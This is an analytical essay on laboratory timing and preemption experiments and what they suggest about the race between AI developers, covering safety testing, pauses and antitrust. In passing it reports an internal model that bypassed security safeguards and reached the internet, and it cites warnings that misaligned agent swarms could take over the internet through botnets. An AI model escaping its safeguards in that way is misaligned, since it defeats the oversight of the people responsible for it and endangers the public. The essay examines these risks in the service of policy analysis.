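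The groups in Bornstein and colleagues' study made each decision together. If instead any member can act for the whole group, belonging to a group may delay a move. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg analyze such a game in *Preemption Contests Between Groups*. The first person to act pays a cost and wins the prize for everyone in their group. The paper's example is competing firms with several divisions.

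Suppose each member of a team gains 10 if the team moves first, and the member who acts pays 4. A member who acts now gets 6 for certain. A member who leaves it to the others gets 10 if one of them acts in time and nothing otherwise, so leaving it to them is better if the chance that one of them acts in time is above 60 percent. A firm may therefore move late even though every division wants it to be first.

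### The chess dispute

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, tested chess players, who practice thinking several moves ahead. A player who stopped on the first turn got $4 and left the opponent $1. The amounts doubled with every pass, and the players got $256 and $64 if nobody stopped. The chess players stopped on the first turn in 69 percent of games, and grandmasters always did.

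Levitt, List and Sadoff's *Checkmate* (2009) used the same payoffs with 206 chess players at two American tournaments and found almost the opposite. The table compares its results with the first study's data, as reproduced in causal-methods' online tutorial *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population* (2020).

| Title of the player who moved first | Stopped at once, first study | Stopped at once, second study |
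|---|---|---|
| All players | 69% of 211 | 4 of 102 |
| Grandmaster | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Master | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |

Differences in skill can't explain this gap, because the grandmasters in the two studies behaved in opposite ways. The second team followed the first study's design closely and told players that they would play the game only once. Unlike the first team, it also had each pair play two other games, which it didn't announce in advance. These extra games don't explain the gap either, because only 1.9 percent of the pairs who played the centipede game first stopped at once.

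Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating. Some agree to a draw before a late-tournament game, or arrange to split the prize money 60–40 whoever wins. One grandmaster volunteered that he would have stopped against an enemy but trusted his opponent as a friend. This may explain why these players passed, but not why those in the first study stopped.

The first study attributes early stopping to players who reason well and expect their opponents to do the same. Its laboratory results support the role of expectations. Only 3 percent of games between students ended on the first turn, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports that stopping at once was ten times as common when students faced chess players. The students presumably reasoned no better in those games, but they had grounds to expect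 their opponents to play differently.

The second study provides the better evidence on reasoning ability because its expert players also competed in the race to 100 described earlier. Whoever reached 100 won $10 and the other player got nothing, so trust and kindness didn't matter. When players could add any number from 1 to 9, the second player could always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57 percent of pairs, a player brought the total to 10 and then hit every later winning total. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 13 percent of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity.

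Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none of the ten stopped on the first turn. First movers who passed on that turn earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have earned by stopping.

Stopping was not clearly the best reply even in the first study. Eleven of its International Masters and Federation Masters (the next title down) passed on the first turn. Eight of them got $2 because the opponent then stopped, and three got $16, for an average of $5.82. This average gives no reason to think passing was a mistake, although eleven games are too few to show that it was better than stopping.

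Good reasoners therefore do not always stop early, but people do stop when they expect their opponent to stop. Brosig-Koch and colleagues likewise conclude from this research that equilibrium play in the centipede game depends on what players know about their opponents. It remains unclear why two similar groups of chess players had such different expectations.

Chess masters are experts at looking ahead, but not at timing an investment or a war. There appear to be no preemption experiments with executives, officials or military officers. *War or Peace*, a study of preemptive attacks with students and other adults as participants, acknowledges this limitation. Partisanship may matter more to politicians, and honor and reputation more to officers, than to these participants.

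### Larger sums of money

Higher payoffs made players in McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede game somewhat more likely to stop on the first turn. *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust* describes a larger effect. In earlier work by the same team, three players with unusually high stakes came close to equilibrium when they played repeatedly in reshuffled groups, while people with smaller stakes behaved very differently.

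High stakes alone do not make players take the pot early. The chess players in the second study started with a pot of $4, ten times McKelvey and Palfrey's 40 cents, but hardly any took it. Seven of the 19 who reached the last turn passed, giving up $64 each. Each pair played the game only once, so players could not learn from trusting the wrong person.

The number of players may also have contributed to the three-player result, since waiting is harder in larger groups. In a systematic review of centipede experiments, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) list the number of players, repetition, the shared gain from passing and the risk of passing among the strongest influences on cooperation.

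In first-strike games, larger sums could make people attack sooner even if they reason no differently. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes a version in which each player had 1,000 yen (about $9) and 30 seconds to press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 500. A player who is sure to be faster should press if the rival's chance of pressing is above 20 percent. If both players are equally likely to be faster, the threshold is 33 percent.

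Multiplying all the amounts by a million would not change these percentages for a player who cares only about average earnings. But pressing replaces the risk of a large loss with a small certain cost, so people who fear large losses more than small ones would press sooner as the stakes grow.

### What practice changes

Practice leads players to act earlier in some games and later in others. In several of the games below, players shifted toward the timing that would have avoided their most visible mistake.

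| Game | What changed with practice | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Race for a single prize | Markups fell | Earlier |
| Centipede game | Later games ended sooner | Earlier |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a known last round | Cooperation unraveled | Earlier |
| Investing without rivals | Thresholds rose toward the optimum | Later |
| Clock game | Sellers waited longer | Later |
| Fight or flight | Early fights became less common | Later |
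| Entry game | No movement toward equilibrium | None |

Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) reexamined prisoner's dilemma games repeated for a fixed number of rounds. With experience, people learned to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. Earlier experiments had seemed to contradict one another, but Embrey and his coauthors found that cooperation broke down in the direction that backward induction predicts under all the payoffs they examined.

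People can also learn with practice that moving first is worth little. In *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2025) had 333 students compete in groups of three for a prize of 240 points over 25 rounds. Each player's chance of winning was their share of the group's total investment, and nobody got their investment back. Players couldn't choose when to move. In some versions, later players saw what earlier ones had invested.

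If all three players invest at once, each should invest about 53 points. If they invest one after another, the researchers' formula gives about 86 points for the first player, 63 for the second and 40 for the third, because a large first investment should discourage the others. In the last five rounds, the first players invested less than the formula gives and the third players invested more. Later players had tended to match large investments instead of backing down, and the first players had learned to invest less.

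### Language models as players

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with 164 people in one six-turn centipede game and 162 in another. The pot started at 40 points and grew by 40 each turn, and whoever took it got three quarters. If nobody took it, the players got nothing in one game and split it equally in the other. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and asked each model for its choice at every turn, without an actual opponent.

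Most models were much more predictable than people, and several took the pot almost every time they could. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, however, passed at every turn in the game with an equal final split. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the pot from the third turn on.

A model that takes the pot at once has not necessarily reasoned well. At the first turn, passing earns more on average than taking if the opponent passes more than 14 percent of the time. Two of the three models that looked most rational, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, had success rates below 23 percent on a test of whether they understood the rules.

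The models behaved more like people when the researchers gave them real participants' answers to a questionnaire about sharing money. Even so, in the game that could end with nothing, a player who flipped a coin at every turn resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each play against copies of itself in a first-strike game of up to ten periods. In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Each version in the table was played 80 times.

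| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, known length | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players, unknown length, with messages | 43% | 33 of 34 |

Knowing which period was last made the models attack early, whereas people who know when a game will end often cooperate until close to the end. However, Chupilkin did not test people, and the models differed, with 96 percent of GPT-5's games ending in an attack across all versions, compared with 33 percent of Sonnet's. Attacking a peaceful rival was the best possible outcome, so greed as well as fear could have led to an attack. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, so a model could not calculate how many peaceful periods a successful attack was worth.

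*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that language models also tended to end a war of attrition early. None of these games ran in real time. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compares people and models in a cooperative card game that depends on timing. Text models receive prompts at simulated time steps, so their timing is hard to compare with people's. Models that operated a computer could succeed as often as people but took much longer. In a race, this delay would lengthen the reaction lag, which made people enter sooner in Calford and Oprea's experiment.

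### Earlier, later or unknown

The table shows how each difference seems to shift timing, compared with students who play alone for small sums.

| Difference | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that decide together | Earlier in the centipede game, unknown in races and clock games | Two experiments |
| Groups in which any member can act | Later | Theory only |
| Expert reasoners | Unknown | Two conflicting studies of chess players |
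| Executives and officials | Unknown | No experiments found |
| Higher stakes | Earlier in repeated centipede games, little effect in a single game | A few experiments, with other differences between them |
| Practice | Earlier in races and centipede games, later in clock games and when investing alone | Many experiments |
| Language models | Mostly earlier, but it depends on the model | Three studies, only one with a human comparison |

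## What the experiments predict about AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI decide when to start training a model, when to use it in their own research and when to release it to the public, and a rival may act first at each step. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and their foreign rivals include the Chinese company DeepSeek. No timing experiments appear to have had such companies as players, so predictions about them are inferences from games played mostly by students for small sums. How much to trust these inferences depends on which game the companies are playing.

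### What counts as coming first

In the race for a single prize, the first investor took everything. An AI developer that releases the best model takes much less, because its rivals keep many of their customers and can overtake it with their next model. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four developers in September 2026, so at least four competing products have paying customers at the same time.

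Developers may also be racing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Coming second in that race might be worth far less, but nobody has experience of it.

A developer will accept costs to be first, up to the difference between what the first and second companies earn. Suppose that leading a generation of models earns 100, and that skipping some safety tests to get there first adds an expected cost of 20. If following earns 70, the developer does better by rushing, which nets 80. If following earns 90, it does better by finishing the tests.

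AI developers can see only some of each other's moves. A release is public at once, but a training run or a model in internal use usually stays hidden until the developer discloses it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

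No single laboratory game fits all of these moves. The matches below are a matter of judgment.

| Move | What rivals see | What a company keeps if it comes second | Closest laboratory game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to train a model | Usually nothing until an announcement | A chance to overtake with its own model | Clock game with hidden sales |
| Using a model to speed up research | Usually nothing | Unknown, perhaps very little | Race for a single prize |
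| Releasing a model | The product itself, at once | Many of its customers | Entry game with a reaction lag |
| Slowing down | Announcements, or reports by outside evaluators | Its market, minus what faster rivals take | Prisoner's dilemma with a reaction lag |

### Preemption or cheap catching up

Many people inside the companies describe a preemption race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

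The best argument for this view is that a lead may grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Suppose one developer is three months ahead and its models let it work twice as fast as its rival. After a year, it would be 15 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. A small head start could then be very valuable, as in the race for a single prize.

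Other evidence suggests that followers catch up cheaply. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the industry with its performance at a low price. OpenAI said it was investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the practice in general, "People will distill our models," and added that this was fine, according to The Hill. Pastor reported that Altman also admitted OpenAI had lost some of its lead.

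Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter on that post thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. If so, the advantage of following has shrunk since 2025.

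The two views conflict only if a lead of a few months is worth the same at every step from training to release. A company can distill a rival's model by asking it questions only after the rival releases it, so a developer that fears copying has a reason to train early and release late, although a late release also means less revenue. By this reasoning, preemption should be strongest in training and internal use, where outsiders see least. This is an inference that evidence about release dates cannot test.

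### Harm to people outside the race

The main thing missing from the laboratory games is harm to outsiders. Players who moved too early usually lost some of their own profit and at worst hurt another player, but a developer that uses or releases a dangerous model too early can harm people outside the race. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

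This harm would not change the developer's calculation. In the example above, suppose that skipping the tests also causes the public an expected loss of 50. Rushing still earns the developer 80 instead of 70. If the law made the developer pay the full 50, rushing would earn only 30 and the developer would finish the tests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers legal liability vital but not sufficient on its own.

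Delay can harm outsiders too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to bring many such cures. The equilibrium timing in a race can therefore be too early or too late for society. Experiments that pay only the players cannot show which, because that depends on the dangers and benefits of the particular model.

AI companies could find restraint easier than laboratory players did. The players usually met new opponents, whereas the companies face the same few rivals for years. The companies can also talk to each other and ask governments to set rules.

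### Experiments framed as a technology race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game to resemble an AI race more closely. They analyze the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine.

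Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units of laboratory currency, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned small amounts each round: if both chose Safe, they got 1 each; if both chose Unsafe, 2 each; and if they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The winner, or each tied player, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

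The rules make it possible to calculate what different choices would earn. The table assumes a nine-round race and separate setback risks for tied players.

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always choose Safe | Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

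At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the players do slightly better if both race than if both are careful, so they have no conflict to solve. At the two higher risks, both do much worse by racing, but a single Unsafe choice against a careful rival is very tempting because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. The similar temptation in the last column may be part of the reason. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

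In later, unplanned analyses, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe in an even race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it again later. Because each choice depends on the whole history of the race, these links are not proof that one player's move caused the other's.

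The evidence for the effect in the title, falling behind, is weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival, being a full step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. The effect also depended on the player's own last move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated relationship was reversed, with players choosing Unsafe slightly more often when they were further ahead.

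Players in this game chose how fast to go rather than when to act, so it is not strictly a timing game. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If most of the damage from an accident fell on the public, a real developer's own risk could resemble the 10 percent version, in which rushing is worthwhile for both companies.

The simulation game Intelligence Rising involves more players and a richer story. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games that facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants play at least four governments or technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google or Baidu, in something close to a race to advanced AI, and can discuss and negotiate decisions that policymakers may soon face. The study reports facilitators' insights and does not compare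 controlled treatments, so it is better suited to finding possible strategies than to measuring how much earlier people move when they have a rival.

### Less waiting, whatever waiting is worth

In the race for a single prize, players with rivals invested much earlier than players alone. They invested at about the same value in both versions of the game, although waiting was worth more in one. This suggests that AI developers in a close race will test their models for less time than they would without rivals, and will barely adjust that time when there is more to learn from testing.

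Reports from 2025 fit the first half. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One current tester called this reckless. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

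A few days later, OpenAI gave a different reason for faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A modest update to a familiar model may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. Both explanations could be true. To separate them, researchers would need testing times for similar models released with and without a rival close behind.

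The second half of the prediction is harder to check because outsiders don't know what a company expects to learn by waiting. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI, but that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, waiting became more valuable while OpenAI's testing reportedly got shorter. This is consistent with the experiment, but the comparison is rough and covers only one company.

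Events in autumn 2026 go against the prediction. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model, and was not a response to an incident. OpenAI delayed training in September after a security failure, and Fortune reported later that month that the company was pausing for a second time.

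A company in a race for a single prize would not give up six weeks if it thought a rival was only a few months behind. The delays therefore suggest that the companies expect coming second to hurt them but not ruin them, at least for one generation of models. OpenAI's delays are weaker evidence, because a security failure may force a company to stop, however intense the competition.

Anthropic's delay may also have a less flattering explanation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its computers to the next stage of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's spending on pretraining before and during the delay would settle the question, but outsiders cannot see it.

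### The most confident developer moves first

The investor with the lowest cost usually won the laboratory race. For an AI developer, the harm it expects from moving too early acts like a higher investment cost, which suggests that the company that sees the least danger will tend to go first.

The investors in the experiment knew their own costs exactly, but AI developers have to estimate the danger. If the developer with the lowest estimate sets the pace, it will usually be underestimating the danger, even if developers' estimates are right on average. Suppose the true expected harm from an early release is 10, and each developer's estimate is independent and equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15. A single estimate averages 10, but the lowest of two averages 8.3, and the lowest of five averages 6.7, a third below the true value.

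Anthropic makes a related argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This forecast is not independent evidence, because Anthropic also uses it to justify not promising to pause alone.

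A developer may also think it is safer than its rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post describes a company that believes things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But if every company believes this about itself, they will all hurry, and most will be wrong about being the safest.

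The company may also ignore its effect on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that being ahead helps Anthropic set an example but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing for the lead. This effect did not arise within a round of the laboratory race, because investors could not see when their rivals had decided to hurry.

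Researchers cannot yet confirm this prediction. Companies do not publish comparable estimates of how much harm a premature release would cause, and a company may release a model first because it has more money, better researchers or more computing power. Researchers could test the prediction if developers wrote down their risk estimates before each release and disclosed them later.

### Quick answers to visible releases

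In clock games, sellers followed one another much faster when they could see each other sell. This suggests that a public release would lead rivals to release sooner, while a training run they don't know about would not.

Altman's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest example. In late January 2025, he called the model impressive and wrote on X, "We will pull up some releases" (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). OpenAI launched o3-mini within days. Altman then said the company needed a new open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025).

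However, BGR suspected that the releases Altman had in mind were connected to o3, a model that OpenAI had already unveiled. A company already about to launch a product loses nothing by presenting it as an answer to a rival. The remark therefore shows that OpenAI wanted to be seen as responding quickly. It may also show that OpenAI moved some release dates, but not by how much.

Release dates often fall close together. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, all within two weeks. But companies that release often will produce such clusters by chance. If four companies each released five models a year on random dates, about 44 percent of releases would fall within a week of a rival's. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler proved that preemption can also make companies move together without any imitation. A new generation of chips that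 reaches all of them at once can have the same effect.

To show that a company's release prompts its rivals to launch sooner, researchers would need to know when the rivals had originally planned to launch. If companies regularly brought planned dates forward after a rival's release, that would support the prediction. If they also did so just before a rival's release, rumors or fear of being beaten could be the cause.

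The part of the prediction about hidden moves is nearly impossible to test from outside, because researchers usually miss the moves that rivals miss. It still matters in practice, because disclosing a training run could either reassure rivals that a company is not far ahead or make them hurry. In the laboratory, seeing rivals move helped people wait only when they could respond before losing much.

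### Restraint that depends on rivals

Laboratory players held back longest when they could see a breach and respond to it quickly, as in the continuous-time prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that a joint slowdown among AI developers will last longer if outsiders can detect cheating quickly and the other companies can respond before the cheater gains much.

For a one-year slowdown with one set of that game's payoffs, Friedman and Oprea's formula gives a cooperation rate of 92 percent if the companies need a week to detect and answer a breach, 65 percent if they need a month, and zero if they need more than about 87 days. Real payoffs are different and unknown, so these numbers are a rough illustration rather than a forecast, but quarterly safety reports would probably be too slow.

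Amodei's first step toward a slowdown addresses this problem. It would place outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to check its practices and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and by late November it had begun working with such evaluators.

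The companies' safety frameworks also depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI later said the framework containing this clause was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

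The clause resembles a strategy in the model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to explain their results, in which a player starts out Safe and then copies the rival's last move. It can discourage a rival from cutting corners, because the rival knows that its advantage won't last. But it also lets one careless release lower standards elsewhere. Requiring OpenAI to confirm the facts first makes it less likely to respond to a false alarm, but also slows its response.

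Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version in February. Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge, and that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy in force since July separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to follow those recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

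OpenAI's clause lets it loosen safeguards after a rival's lapse, while Anthropic promises stricter safeguards if rivals adopt them too. If every company took Anthropic's position on the strictest measures, each could wait for the others to go first, much as the players in Sgroi's experiment could gain by letting others guess first. Outside evaluators could help by giving each company grounds for the confidence in its rivals that its promise requires.

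Competition may not be the only reason for these clauses. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on all developers and that a careful company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. That argument could hold even if Anthropic had no interest in profit. The clauses would look the same in either case, so the useful evidence is whether a company tightens its safeguards when its rivals do.

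### The slowdown and the lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, four rivals endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Fast replies like these show that the companies can answer each other's public moves within hours. But they gave up very little by agreeing that day, whereas a player who kept cooperating in the laboratory risked money every second. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to acting on the agreement, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump.

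Critics offered other motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that if they didn't, their call for a slowdown was a bid to shape regulation in their favor. EconoTimes asked in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether it was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Anthropic's delay in November partly answers Sacks's challenge, since it came before any law required it. So does its trial of a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve future models.

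On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination.

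The plaintiffs' distinction bears on the central difficulty of a preemption game, which is that if slowing down alone means losing ground, a company may do it only when it expects others to follow. Companies form that expectation partly by talking to each other. In the preventive-war experiment, non-binding messages cut the rate of fighting by about half. If the threat of lawsuits makes companies avoid these talks, restraint will probably become rarer. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought the work did not have to wait for one.

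But the theory also supports the plaintiffs' worry. When rivals can see each other's moves and respond quickly, they find it easier to hold back, whether from releasing dangerous models or from cutting prices. The US Department of Justice once objected to airlines' shared fare system because it helped them keep prices up. A joint delay benefits the public if it prevents a disaster, but harms customers if it only postpones better products. The companies would behave in much the same way in both cases, so a court or regulator has to examine what they do with the extra time.

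Even a successful agreement among American companies could slow development for only a limited time. Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

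A temporary pause by an AI developer resembles the brief, reversible attacks in Cheung and Friedman's game. Because the developer can end it, the pause is easier to try than a permanent commitment, but rivals learn less from it about how long the restraint will last.
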